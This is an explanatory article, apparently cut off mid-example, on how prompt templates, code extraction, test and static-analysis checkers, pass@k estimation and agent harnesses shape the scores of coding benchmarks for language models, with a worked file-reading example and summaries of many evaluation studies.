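# How prompt templates and expected call patterns distort benchmarks of AI-written code

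## How a coding benchmark turns an answer into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic method of grading the answers. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to measure how well a language model writes code and to compare models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, one of the best-known benchmarks, which has 164 short Python problems. Each problem comes with a handful of tests that a correct program should pass.

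Automatic grading lets a laboratory score thousands of programs without anyone reading them one by one. The published percentage depends on the model, but also on the wording around each task, the software that extracts the code from the response, and the rule that separates a pass from a failure, all of which the benchmark's developers write. A mistake in any of these can change the score even though the quality of the code stays the same.

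### One task from start to finish

In an invented example, a benchmark stores this task description: "Return the first line of a text file, without the line break. For an empty file, return an empty string." It also stores a signature, `first_line(path)`, which fixes the function's name and input. The other two parts are a reference solution, which is a human-written answer to the task, and some tests. Every task in the Python benchmark from *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) has these four parts.

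The model does not receive the stored task as it stands. A program called the harness, which sends the prompts, collects the answers and runs the grading, first inserts the task into a prompt template. The template is a fixed text with slots, the same for every task in the benchmark:

```
Write a Python function for the task below.
Put your code in a Markdown code block marked "python".

Task: {description}
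Signature: {signature}
```

Some templates also include a demonstration example, a solved task that shows the model what kind of answer the builder wants.

What comes back is ordinary text. A typical response has a sentence of introduction, a block of code and a remark about how the code works. Python cannot run the English sentences, so the harness has to extract the program. In this case it keeps whatever stands inside the first code block marked "python":

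```python
def first_line(path):
    f = open(path)
    line = f.readline()
    f.close()
    return line.rstrip("\n")
```

The extracted code then goes to the checker, which automatically decides whether the answer passes. Suppose the checker consists of two tests. One creates a file with the lines "red" and "blue" and checks that the function returns "red". The other creates an empty file and checks that the function returns an empty string. Both are hidden tests, meaning the harness uses them for grading but the model never sees them. The function above passes both, so the harness records a 1. If it had failed either test, the harness would have recorded a 0, because benchmarks of this type usually give no credit for passing only some of the tests. The benchmark score is the average of these ones and zeros over all tasks.

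Extracting the code from a model's output involves choices that can affect the score. The Codex models that Chen and colleagues tested continued a piece of code instead of replying to a request, and would keep writing more functions after the one wanted. The harness therefore stopped the model at the first new line beginning with `def`, `class`, `print` or a few other strings. This rule is sensible for short problems, but it would also cut off a helper function that a model defined below the main one, and the main function would then crash when it called the missing helper.

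### Running the code and reading the code

Tests are one of the two main kinds of checker. They run the program on chosen inputs and compare its behavior with the expected behavior. HumanEval uses tests, as does SWE-bench, whose tasks require changes to several files of a real software project.

The benchmark runs the generated program, even though it has a reference solution to compare with, because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues argue that a score based on resemblance to a reference cannot account for the many programs that behave identically to it, whereas a test checks only the result, not how the program reaches it.

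Tests also miss some faults, because they check only the inputs someone chose, and only for the short time the test runs. If an answer to the invented task never closed its file, it would still pass both hidden tests. In a server that runs for months, the same mistake could leave so many files open that the server reaches the operating system's limit and can't open any more.

The other main kind of checker, static analysis, can catch this sort of fault, because it examines the text of a program without running it. Searching the text for the word "close" would be a crude way to do so, since the word might occur in a comment or in the name of a variable. Static analysers therefore often start by converting the code into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure that represents each assignment, call or loop as a node and drops details such as spacing and comments. Python's *ast*, a module of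 the standard library, builds such trees for Python code. These are the three lines of the answer that handle the file:

```python
f = open(path)
line = f.readline()
f.close()
```

And this is their tree, slightly abbreviated:

```
Module
  Assign   target: Name f
           value:  Call   function: Name open
                          argument: Name path
  Assign   target: Name line
           value:  Call   function: Attribute readline of Name f
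  Expr     value:  Call   function: Attribute close of Name f
```

Each of the three lines has become one branch of the tree. The first two assign the result of a function call to a variable. The third calls a function without storing the result, so Python wraps the call in a node named `Expr`. A checker can walk through the tree from top to bottom and record each `Call` node to get the sequence *open, readline, close*.

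It then compares the sequence with a usage pattern, a rule for which calls, checks or error handling should surround a given library call. For the invented task, the pattern might be "after `open`, call `close`", which the answer satisfies. In *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, Zhong and Wang (2023) grade Java answers this way in their benchmark RobustAPI. API stands for application programming interface, the set of functions that a library offers to programs that use it.

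Checking code for a usage pattern is much looser than comparing it word for word with a reference solution, but it still compares the code with an expected form. The objection about equivalent programs still applies, though less strongly, because a programmer may have several proper ways to close a file.

(A third option is to have another language model judge the answer. Such a judge is also a checker, and it can make the same two kinds of error as the others.)

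### Pass@1 and pass@k

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a correct program one time and a faulty one the next. Benchmarks account for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes the checker. Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer passes.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k answers per task and see whether any of them passes, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of answers, n, count the number c that pass, and calculate

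pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, then average over the tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible selections that contain no passing answer.

Suppose a model answers the invented task five times and two answers pass. Then n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 pairs of answers, and C(3, 2) = 3 of these consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, which is the share of answers that passed. When fewer than k answers failed, every selection of k answers includes a pass, so pass@k is 1.

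Chen and colleagues' formula gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. If each answer passes independently with probability p, any given group of k answers fails entirely with probability (1−p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the observed share of groups that failed entirely, so it equals (1−p)^k on average. A simpler method is to raise the failure rate of single answers to the power k and subtract the result from 1. For example, a failure rate of 0.6 gives a 0.36 chance that two answers both fail, and so a pass@2 of 0.64. This method is correct if the true failure probability is known, but Chen and colleagues show that its result is too low on average when the rate is estimated from a few answers. Their formula is still in use, for instance in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training models to write code in several programming languages.

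Pass@k for large k applies when someone can recognise the passing answer among the k, which a user without tests cannot do. Pass@1 conventionally means one attempt without help. Siddeeq and colleagues show the model some public tests and allow one repair if the first attempt fails them, so they state that their result is not the conventional pass@1.

### How a good answer gets a zero

Every scoring step can cause a correct program to be recorded as a failure. In each of the following cases, the model has solved the invented task.

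If the builder forgets the signature line in the template, the model receives only the description, which doesn't include the required function name. It might choose a reasonable name such as `read_first_line`. The hidden tests call `first_line`, so Python finds no function of that name and both tests fail, however well the function is written.

The extractor can still lose the code after the template is fixed. Suppose a response first shows how to call the function in a one-line block, then defines the function in a second block. Both blocks are marked "python", as the template required. The extractor keeps the first and discards the second, so the checker receives a call to a function that does not exist.

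The usage pattern may not fit the answer. Many Python programmers would write the file handling like this:

```python
with open(path) as f:
    line = f.readline()
```

The `with` statement closes the file automatically at the end of the indented block. The syntax tree has a `With` node containing calls to `open` and `readline`, but no call to `close`, so a checker that requires a literal `close` reports a fault. Yet this version is safer than the three-line one, because it closes the file even if an error interrupts the reading.

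Lastly, a test can be overly strict, meaning it requires an implementation detail the prompt does not mention. For example, the builder might avoid creating real files by replacing `open` with a stand-in that supports only `readline` and `close`, the calls the reference solution uses. An answer that fetches the first line with `next(f, "")` would crash on the stand-in, even though it works on every real text file.

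The results file records a zero in all four cases, just as it does for a model that cannot write code to read a file.

### False rejection and false acceptance

Mistakes in the other direction happen too. If the only non-empty test file had held the single word "red", an answer that returned the entire file would have passed. A checker that requires only `open` followed by `close` will pass a program that opens the file, closes it and then tries to read from it, which crashes every time. Comparing the verdict with the truth gives four possibilities:

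| | The code does what the task asked | The code does not do what the task asked |
|---|---|---|
| **The checker passes it** | Correct pass | False acceptance |
| **The checker fails it** | False rejection | Correct failure |

False rejections lower the score and false acceptances raise it, so a total can be right by accident. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are good, and that the checker fails six of the good ones and passes six of the bad ones. The reported score is 60%, which is the true rate, although twelve answers have the wrong grade. The errors can also affect some models more than others. If the checker looks for a call to `close`, a model that usually writes `with` will score lower than an equally able model that usually writes `close`, and a reader of the ranking would mistake this for a difference in skill.

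False acceptance is a bigger problem when k is high. If each wrong answer had an independent 5% chance of passing the tests, a model that produced ten wrong answers would have about a 40% chance of at least one pass. Real errors are not independent, since weak tests tend to let the same mistake through repeatedly, but more wrong answers still raise the chance of a false pass.

### What the score is evidence for

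Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim that someone makes from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the links it depends on: a benchmark represents a phenomenon of interest with a task, scores the task with a metric, and is then used to support a claim about the phenomenon. The same score can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. A pass on the invented task is good evidence that this program handles two particular files correctly, fairly weak evidence that the model can write file-handling code in general, and almost no evidence about whether the model could maintain a large program.

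Failures need even more careful interpretation, because a failed check describes one response under one template, one extractor and one checker, while saying that the model cannot do the task is a claim about every reasonable way of asking. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if, among other possibilities, a better prompt or a little further training would get it to perform the task. By that standard, a zero caused by a missing function name shows nothing about capability, and even a faulty program shows only that the model did not succeed this time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly states that a prompt that suits a model badly gives little information about what the model could do with a suitable one.

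Evaluators can address this before drawing conclusions. The guidance recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs, because an average score doesn't reveal formatting errors or misunderstood instructions. Bean and colleagues suggest testing separately whether a model can follow a strict output format, and allowing retries. For the invented task, an evaluator could ask the model to put a given, correct function into the required code block. If the harness can't extract even that function, the problem is in how the format is handled, and the zero on the original task doesn't show that the model can't read the first line of a file.

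## Writing the prompt template and measuring how far it moves the score

A prompt template consists of a few parts, and a builder can change each of them separately. For the file-reading benchmark, a full template might look like this, with the labels on the left added only for the reader:

```
[instruction]       Write a Python function for the task below.
[task]              {description}
[signature]         {signature}
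[input and output]  {input_output}
[demonstration]     Example task: return the larger of two numbers.
                    Example answer: def larger(a, b): return max(a, b)
[format request]    Put your code in a Markdown code block marked "python".
```

Some edits only reword this text. For example, replacing the original instruction with "Implement the following task as a Python function" adds no information. Other edits, such as deleting the signature or adding the sentence "The file may be empty", change how much information the model has.

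When prompts differ only in wording, no version is more correct than another, so the benchmark builder can try several and average the results. Changing the information in a prompt changes what the benchmark measures. Averaging results from a prompt that includes a function signature with results from one that omits it would therefore mix two different tasks. If a prompt omits something the hidden tests require, the builder has to fix the prompt or the tests.

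### Rewording the template

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, tested rewording on its own. They split each benchmark's template by hand into a tree with four kinds of node: ordinary text, section tags such as "ANSWER", the brackets or symbols around a tag, and the delimiters between sections. They then defined five operations: paraphrase a text, paraphrase a tag, change a tag's capitalization, change the symbols around it, or change a delimiter. None of these adds or removes a node, so the template's structure stays the same.

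GPT-4o supplied the new wording for randomly chosen operations. A single change can make a template contradict itself, for instance if the tag becomes "RESULT" while the instructions still ask for "ANS". The researchers wrote rules to detect such conflicts and had GPT-4o repair them. For longer texts, they rejected paraphrases that an automatic similarity score rated too far in meaning from the original, and they checked the rest by hand. Each task had 100 templates, the original and 99 variants.

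The eight tasks come from three benchmarks. In the two CRUXEval tasks, the model predicts the input or output of a short Python function. In the four TestEval tasks, it writes tests for a given Python program. In the last two, from the Java benchmark CoderUJB, it judges whether a function has a defect and writes a test based on a bug report. Pan and colleagues left out HumanEval because its prompts are too simple to vary much, so their experiment doesn't directly test how templates affect writing a function from a description. They ran all the templates on ten open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, which were small even in 2025.

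Across the 100 templates, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct's pass@5 on one CRUXEval task ranged from 5.4% below its original score to 11% above it. These changes are relative, so an original score of 50% would range from 47.3% to 55.5%. Some single edits had larger effects. In one TestEval task, changing "Your test method should begin with:" to "Initiate your test method with:" cut CodeLlama-13B's pass rate from 0.78 to 0.46 but raised Mistral-7B's from 0.50 to 0.55.

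The summary figures in the paper are harder to interpret than these cases. In 24% of the 80 combinations of model and task, the original template scored more than one standard deviation from the average template, which Pan and colleagues count as substantial. But this measures how unusual the original template's score was, not how widely the scores varied, and about 32% of values in a normal distribution are more than one standard deviation from the mean. They also report that the best template beat the original by more than 10% in 39% of combinations. The best of 100 results will be high partly through luck, and even a small gain is large in relative terms when the original score is low. These results therefore don't show that rewording a template typically changes the score by 10%.

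Rankings were steadier than scores. Pan and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every template ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across all ten models, W was between 0.83 and 0.94 on seven of the tasks. It was only 0.30 on defect detection, but the paper's listed scores for that task were between 0.42 and 0.58, close to what guessing between two options would give, so there may have been little real difference between the models. Models of similar ability changed places more often. Among the three sizes of CodeLlama, agreement fell to 0.61 on one test-writing task and 0.49 on another.

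No template was best for every model either. For each pair of models, Pan and colleagues took each model's 20 best templates and divided the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was between 0.11 and 0.21, depending on the task, while two lists drawn at random would give about 0.11. A benchmark builder who tunes the template on one model therefore can't assume it suits the others.

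### Adding information to the prompt

The amount of information in a prompt can move scores much further. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) built PartialOrderEval, which gives each task 41 prompts with different amounts of detail. It covers the 164 HumanEval problems and 120 C++ problems from ParEval, a scientific computing benchmark. Half of the ParEval problems require OpenMP, a system for running parts of a program in parallel.

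The least detailed prompt contains only the signature and any necessary imports. GPT-4.1 wrote the most detailed one, which describes the reference solution step by step without copying its code. Zi and colleagues produced the prompts in between by summarising the long description to various word limits, or by deleting some of its paragraphs or sentences.

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B passed 28% of HumanEval tasks with no description, 80% with a 50-word summary and 86% with a 100-word summary, about the same as with the original prompts. More detail helped little. On the OpenMP problems, its score rose from 67% with the original prompts to 97% with the most detailed ones, higher than its HumanEval score.

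The near-perfect score shows that the model can turn a detailed plan for a parallel program into code, but not that it can devise the plan, because the long descriptions come from the solutions. The researchers also edited or regenerated 25 of the 120 ParEval descriptions because this same model had not reached an 80% pass rate with them, so the score is partly a result of how the descriptions were written.

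To find out which details helped, Zi and colleagues labelled the contents of the summaries and checked what became more common as the summaries grew longer. Input and output specifications, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns increased most. This is only a correlation, since these details all increased together with length, and the researchers call for experiments that remove one detail at a time.

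CodePromptEval, from *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024), varies five ingredients of the prompt: a signature, two input-output examples, a list of available packages, a persona ("as a software developer who follows best coding practices") and a request to think step by step. It uses a full factorial design, in which each ingredient is either present or absent and each of the 221 Python tasks appears in all 32 combinations. Half of the prompts contain the signature and half don't, and the other ingredients are equally common in both halves, so comparing the halves isolates the signature's effect. The design also shows whether one ingredient changes the effect of another.

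GPT-4o's pass@1 ranged from 47.1%, with only the request to think step by step, to 57.5%, with the signature and examples. The signature had the clearest benefit. Examples also helped GPT-4o and Llama 3, but had no statistically significant effect on Mistral. The other three ingredients had no statistically significant effect on any model.

The harness renamed each generated function to the name that the tests call, so the signature helped by more than supplying that name. Without a signature, the models more often misjudged the number or order of the arguments, and the function crashed when the tests called it. The examples also supplied information. In a task about converting nanoseconds to a time, one example showed the exact output format, including the time zone. These examples concern the task itself, unlike the demonstration examples that Zhong and Wang vary in RobustAPI.

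### Wording and missing requirements in one experiment

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, compared both kinds of change on HumanEval and on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. GPT-5-mini altered the task descriptions in three ways. It replaced precise words and names with vaguer ones, removed one requirement, or added typing and formatting errors. The researchers then ran ten models, including GPT-5-mini itself and Claude Sonnet 4, on the original and altered prompts. The average changes in pass@1, in percentage points, were:

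| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to repetition in the problem statements. A HumanEval problem usually has one short description, whereas a contest problem also has a list of constraints, a format specification and worked samples, which often repeat the same information. If one sentence in a contest problem becomes vague, the model can still find the requirement elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how likely the models are to have seen the problems during training.

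The vaguer versions mixed paraphrase with renaming, so the researchers also ran HumanEval with the descriptions paraphrased but the function names intact. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.7% on the original prompts, 96.3% on the paraphrases (a difference of one task) and 89.0% when the functions were also renamed. A function name such as `intersperse` is a useful hint about what the function should do, so a template or task set that replaces it with something vaguer removes information. GPT-5-mini lost more from the paraphrase (5.4 points) than from the renaming (another 1.9). The share of its programs that ran at all also fell, from 97.6% to 91.5%, so crashes may account for much of its loss.

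Average scores on LiveCodeBench barely changed, but many individual results did. With vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 52 problems that it had failed before and failed 64 that it had solved. Akli and colleagues examined the improvements and suggest that certain words lead models towards a memorised but wrong solution. In one problem about exchanging currencies, a model wrote a correct program after "currency" was replaced with "resource".

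Some of these improvements are probably due to chance. Sixty-nine problems improved in at least two models under vaguer wording, but about 58 would have done so if each model's improvements had fallen on random problems. The researchers describe their explanations as hypotheses that still need controlled experiments.

### Stronger models and rigid scoring

Older results can make wording look more important than it is for current models. He, Rungta and colleagues reported in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) that GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on a code translation task varied by up to 40% between plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML versions of the same prompt. The largest code translation gap in the paper's results table is smaller, from 66.5 to 78.4 on a measure of text similarity. A newer GPT-4 model's score on HumanEval varied only from 82.9% to 86.6%.

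Another GPT-4 version's score fell from 76.2% with plain text to 22.0% with JSON. When He and colleagues read the responses, they found that the model usually wrote out its reasoning and stopped before producing any code.

Part of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares fixed rules for extracting and matching answers with grading by another language model. The fixed rules produced much larger score differences between prompts, often because they missed valid answers in an unexpected form. Well-designed rules were about as stable as the model judge. Code benchmarks that run tests don't have to match answers, but they still need to extract the program from the response.

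*Brittlebench* (2026) describes a related failure on HumanEval. Changing individual words in the prompt brought some scores close to zero, because the models copied the altered words into their programs, which then didn't run. These low scores aren't evidence that the models had stopped understanding the problems.

A few newer experiments still find effects from wording alone. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) added different social framings, such as pressure, to LiveCodeBench tasks without changing their content. Correctness changed significantly for Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. By contrast, *PromptResponse* (2026) found at most slight gains from putting HumanEval into other formats, and a version rewritten by a language model did worse.

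There is little evidence on frontier models. *Brittlebench* mainly uses multiple-choice questions. In one of its comparisons, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 76.8% and 80.1% when the prompts were altered, and GPT-5 scored between 73.2% and 74.8%. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of optimisation problems, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 coding tasks after another AI system had rewritten the descriptions. The share of programs that ran rose by 5 points, while another metric fell by 5. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the model already did well on the metric that fell, so some decline was likely even if the wording had no effect.

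CRUXEval scores also have less room to vary than they did for Pan and colleagues' models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 predicts program output with 99.12% accuracy. Rewording the prompt can hardly raise a score that high, although it could still lower it.

None of these studies tests the flagship models of late 2026 on a coding benchmark with many equivalent templates. The large effects come mostly from small or older models, and the results for stronger models suggest shifts of a few points when the prompt's content stays the same. A few points can still decide a close ranking, so a benchmark builder has to measure the effect on the models being tested.

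### Running several templates

*State of What Art?* (2024) called for evaluating models on several prompts instead of one. For a coding benchmark, the builder can first decide which requirements, signature, examples and format request every template must contain. Five or ten templates that express this content differently are enough for a first measurement.

A language model can draft the variants, but someone should compare each one with the original. *SPARK* (2026) found that model-written rewordings of programming problems kept the meaning in 96.4% of cases on average, but in just under 80% when the model turned a statement into a question. Reviewers should look especially for small additions. For example, "Return the first line and close the file" gives the model a requirement that the original file-reading task left unstated, though it may read like a paraphrase.

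Before the main run, the builder should also repeat the extractor check, with a function known to be correct, on every template.

Every model should then answer every task under every template. If model A gets the first template and model B the second, a gap in their scores could come from either the models or the wording. It also helps to run one template twice to see how many grades change when the wording stays the same. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) repeated identical requests with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, and Llama 3.3 and Claude 3 Haiku still produced noticeably different code. If ten grades change between two identical runs, ten changed grades between two templates are not evidence that the wording mattered.

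The builder should decide before seeing any results which templates count and whether the headline score will be their mean or the score on one named template. A builder who chooses afterwards may be tempted to pick the template that favours a preferred model. Giving each model its own best template is fair only if every model gets the same template search. That search should use tasks separate from the scored ones, because the winning template's score on the tasks used to select it will be too high.

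The published result should include the mean, the lowest and highest scores, the number of templates and any changes in rank. The number of templates matters because a range tends to widen as templates are added, so a range over five templates is not directly comparable to Pan and colleagues' range over 100.

Benchmarks need separate scores for prompts that give different amounts of information. A benchmark builder who wants to know how models handle brief requests can run a short and a detailed version of each task, with several wordings of each. *RealSWE* (2026) similarly separates the information in a user's request from its linguistic style, and varies both to test coding agents.

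### A worked example with 164 tasks

Suppose two models each answer the same 164 tasks under five equivalent templates, once per template. These invented results show how many tasks each model passes:

| Template | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 131 (79.9%) | 126 (76.8%) | A |
| 2 | 128 (78.0%) | 129 (78.7%) | B |
| 3 | 134 (81.7%) | 129 (78.7%) | A |
| 4 | 130 (79.3%) | 125 (76.2%) | A |
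| 5 | 133 (81.1%) | 127 (77.4%) | A |
| Mean | 131.2 (80.0%) | 127.2 (77.6%) | A |

Model A's scores span 3.7 points. For comparison, the standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 164, this is 0.031, or about 3 points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 6 points either way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate a standard error of 4 points for HumanEval at a 50% pass rate.

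The template spread of 3.7 is well below 6, but that does not show that the spread is sampling error. The standard error describes how much the score would vary if the builder had drawn a different set of 164 tasks from the same source, and all five templates use the same set. If that set happens to contain many easy tasks, every score rises, and the increase largely cancels when one template's score is subtracted from another's.

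A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at each task under both templates. Between templates 2 and 3, model A gains six passes. Let g be the number of tasks it passes only under template 3, and l the number it passes only under template 2. The standard error of the difference is then

√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n.

If six tasks changed from fail to pass and none changed the other way, the standard error is 1.5 points, and the 3.7-point difference is about two and a half times that. If 23 tasks improved and 17 got worse, the net gain is still six, but the standard error is 3.8 points, so the difference could easily be noise. An unpaired calculation gives 4.4 points in both cases because it uses only the totals. Even the first result needs some caution because the builder chose templates 2 and 3 after seeing that they scored lowest and highest of the five.

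The comparison between models should be paired as well. For each task, the builder calculates the share of templates under which A passed and subtracts B's share. The average of the 164 differences is 2.4 points in A's favour. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, their mean has a standard error of 25/√164, or about 2 points. The 95% interval is roughly −1.4 to 6.3 points, so A's lead on four of the five templates does not establish that it would lead on new tasks of the same kind.

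Treating the 5 × 164 = 820 answers from each model as independent would make the result look more certain than it is, because a task that is hard under one wording is usually hard under the others. To estimate uncertainty, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, keeping all paraphrases of each one together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such grouped data and recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores.

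More templates would give a better estimate of how much the wording matters, and repeated answers would reduce the randomness in each grade. But the builder would learn little from either about tasks outside the original 164. If the interval for the difference between A and B is still too wide after averaging, the benchmark needs more tasks.

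## Choosing the answer format and the tools the model works through

Averaging over several templates does not help if the harness loses correct programs under all of them. The extractor has to cope with the answers that models actually give, which may not look the way the builder expected. Suppose a model responds to the file-reading task like this:

````
You need one import:

```python
from pathlib import Path
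```

Then define the function:

```python
def first_line(path):
    with Path(path).open() as f:
        return f.readline().rstrip("\n")
```
````

Together, the two blocks are a correct answer. The earlier rule of keeping the first block would again lose the function. If the extractor keeps only the last block, the function crashes because `Path` is undefined without the import. Joining all the blocks works here, but it fails when a response ends with a usage example such as `print(first_line("notes.txt"))`, because the grading machine has no file with that name.

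Models also leave out the code markers or add sentences where the extractor should find only code. The extractor in *APILOT* (2024), a system that steers models away from outdated library functions, found code in 98.6% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which tests translation between programming languages, reports that telling models to leave out explanations is ineffective, so its extractor scores each line by whether it looks like code or prose.

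More structured formats cause other problems. For example, a model that puts a program inside a JSON string sometimes escapes the line breaks twice, so the decoded program contains a backslash and an "n" in place of each line break. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), pass rates fall close to zero unless the harness corrects this.

A missing import or wrong function name can also be the model's own mistake. *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (2024) found both among the causes of failure on HumanEval. The error message is the same whether the model omitted the import or the extractor removed it, so someone has to check the original response to find the cause.

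One way to test the extractor is to compare it with other extraction rules. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), 33.10% of one model's answers were valid code when the harness took the last block, and 33.12% were valid when it accepted an answer with any valid block. The extractor therefore did not cause the low rate. Nearly all the invalid programs had an extra closing bracket.

### The 114 tasks that six models failed

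Format can matter after extraction too, when the program runs but prints its result in the wrong layout. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, ran six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 865 Python tasks, with one answer per task. All six failed 114 of them: one from HumanEval, two from MBPP (a set of basic problems), 35 from LiveCodeBench and 76 from BigCodeBench-Hard, which tests the use of software libraries. The researchers read the programs alongside the failed tests and found four patterns:

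| Pattern | Tasks | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 67 | A sales forecast that cannot handle a trend that changes direction |
| Wrong type of problem | 45 | Checking for balanced brackets when the task asks about nested ones |
| Formatting mistake | 42 | Returning 23 without the quotation marks the task requires |
| Mishandled edge case | 29 | Converting the files in a folder but missing its subfolders |

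The counts add up to more than 114 because some tasks showed several patterns.

Formatting mistakes therefore appeared in 37% of the tasks, but correcting the format would not necessarily have turned all of those failures into passes, since some tasks had other problems. The 37% is also a poor estimate of the share of ordinary failures that involve formatting. If a test requires a layout that nobody could guess from the prompt, every model is likely to fail, so such tasks are probably more common among the 114 than elsewhere.

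Strict tests sometimes favored a weaker model. Llama 3.3 had the most failures of the six models on HumanEval and MBPP but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard. In one task on a range of network addresses, Claude Sonnet 4's code skipped two special addresses, as programmers conventionally do. Llama's code went through every address, as a literal reading of the prompt required, and passed.

### When the model works as an agent

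An agent reads files, runs commands and changes a software project over many steps, so it doesn't have to put its whole program into one response. The checker then tests the result. The harness does much of what a prompt template would otherwise do. It supplies the general instructions and the tools, controls how each command's output appears to the model, and shortens the conversation when it grows too long.

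In 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran the same models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks from real software projects. Terminus-2 gives the model a command line and no other tools. Codex CLI is OpenAI's own coding agent. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these pass rates, along with those that OpenAI reported:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Reported by OpenAI |
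|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The 12.4-point gap for GPT-5.4-mini is almost five standard errors, even if one treats the two runs as separate samples of tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap for the full GPT-5.4 is only about 1.6 standard errors. The harness also changes how much model size seems to matter. GPT-5.4 beats nano by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 and by 2.6 in Codex CLI.

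CAIS compared whole harnesses, so the results can't show whether the instructions, the editing tool or something else made the difference. OpenAI may have trained these models to use Codex's tools, which would explain the pattern, but the experiment doesn't test that. The choice of harness doesn't fully account for a score, since all three models did worse in CAIS's Codex runs than in OpenAI's. A plain command line also isn't a handicap for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported, although other settings may have differed.

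### Comparing a harness with a rerun

As with prompt templates, rerunning a model in the same harness shows how much of the difference between two harnesses could be chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning without changes. Switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

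Some combinations of model and harness did differ in score. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way, of which 33 failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase is consistent with the length limit lowering OpenCode's score, but it is not statistically significant.

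*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repairs or removes many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, reports similar results. Across three harnesses, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. However, the first two models scored at least 95% with every harness, which left little room for a harness to raise their scores.

Some studies found much larger gaps between harnesses. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose agent harnesses, averaging three runs of each. The best beat the worst by 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and by 10.2 with the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests how agents handle constraints on their work, GPT-5.4-mini scored 58.5% in the OpenCode harness and 30.8% in Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. The choice among established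 coding harnesses seems to matter little for strong models, but a builder can't assume this for a new harness or a smaller model.

Harnesses with similar scores can also use very different numbers of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three harnesses on 50 tasks and found that their scores differed by at most 8 points, but one used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Under a tight token limit, the harness that used more tokens would fail some tasks it could otherwise solve.

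### How the model writes an edit

Changing a large file usually means describing an edit, because repeating the whole file would be slow and expensive. One common format is the unified diff. This one adds the missing `rstrip` to an earlier draft of the file-reading function:

```
@@ -4,2 +4,2 @@
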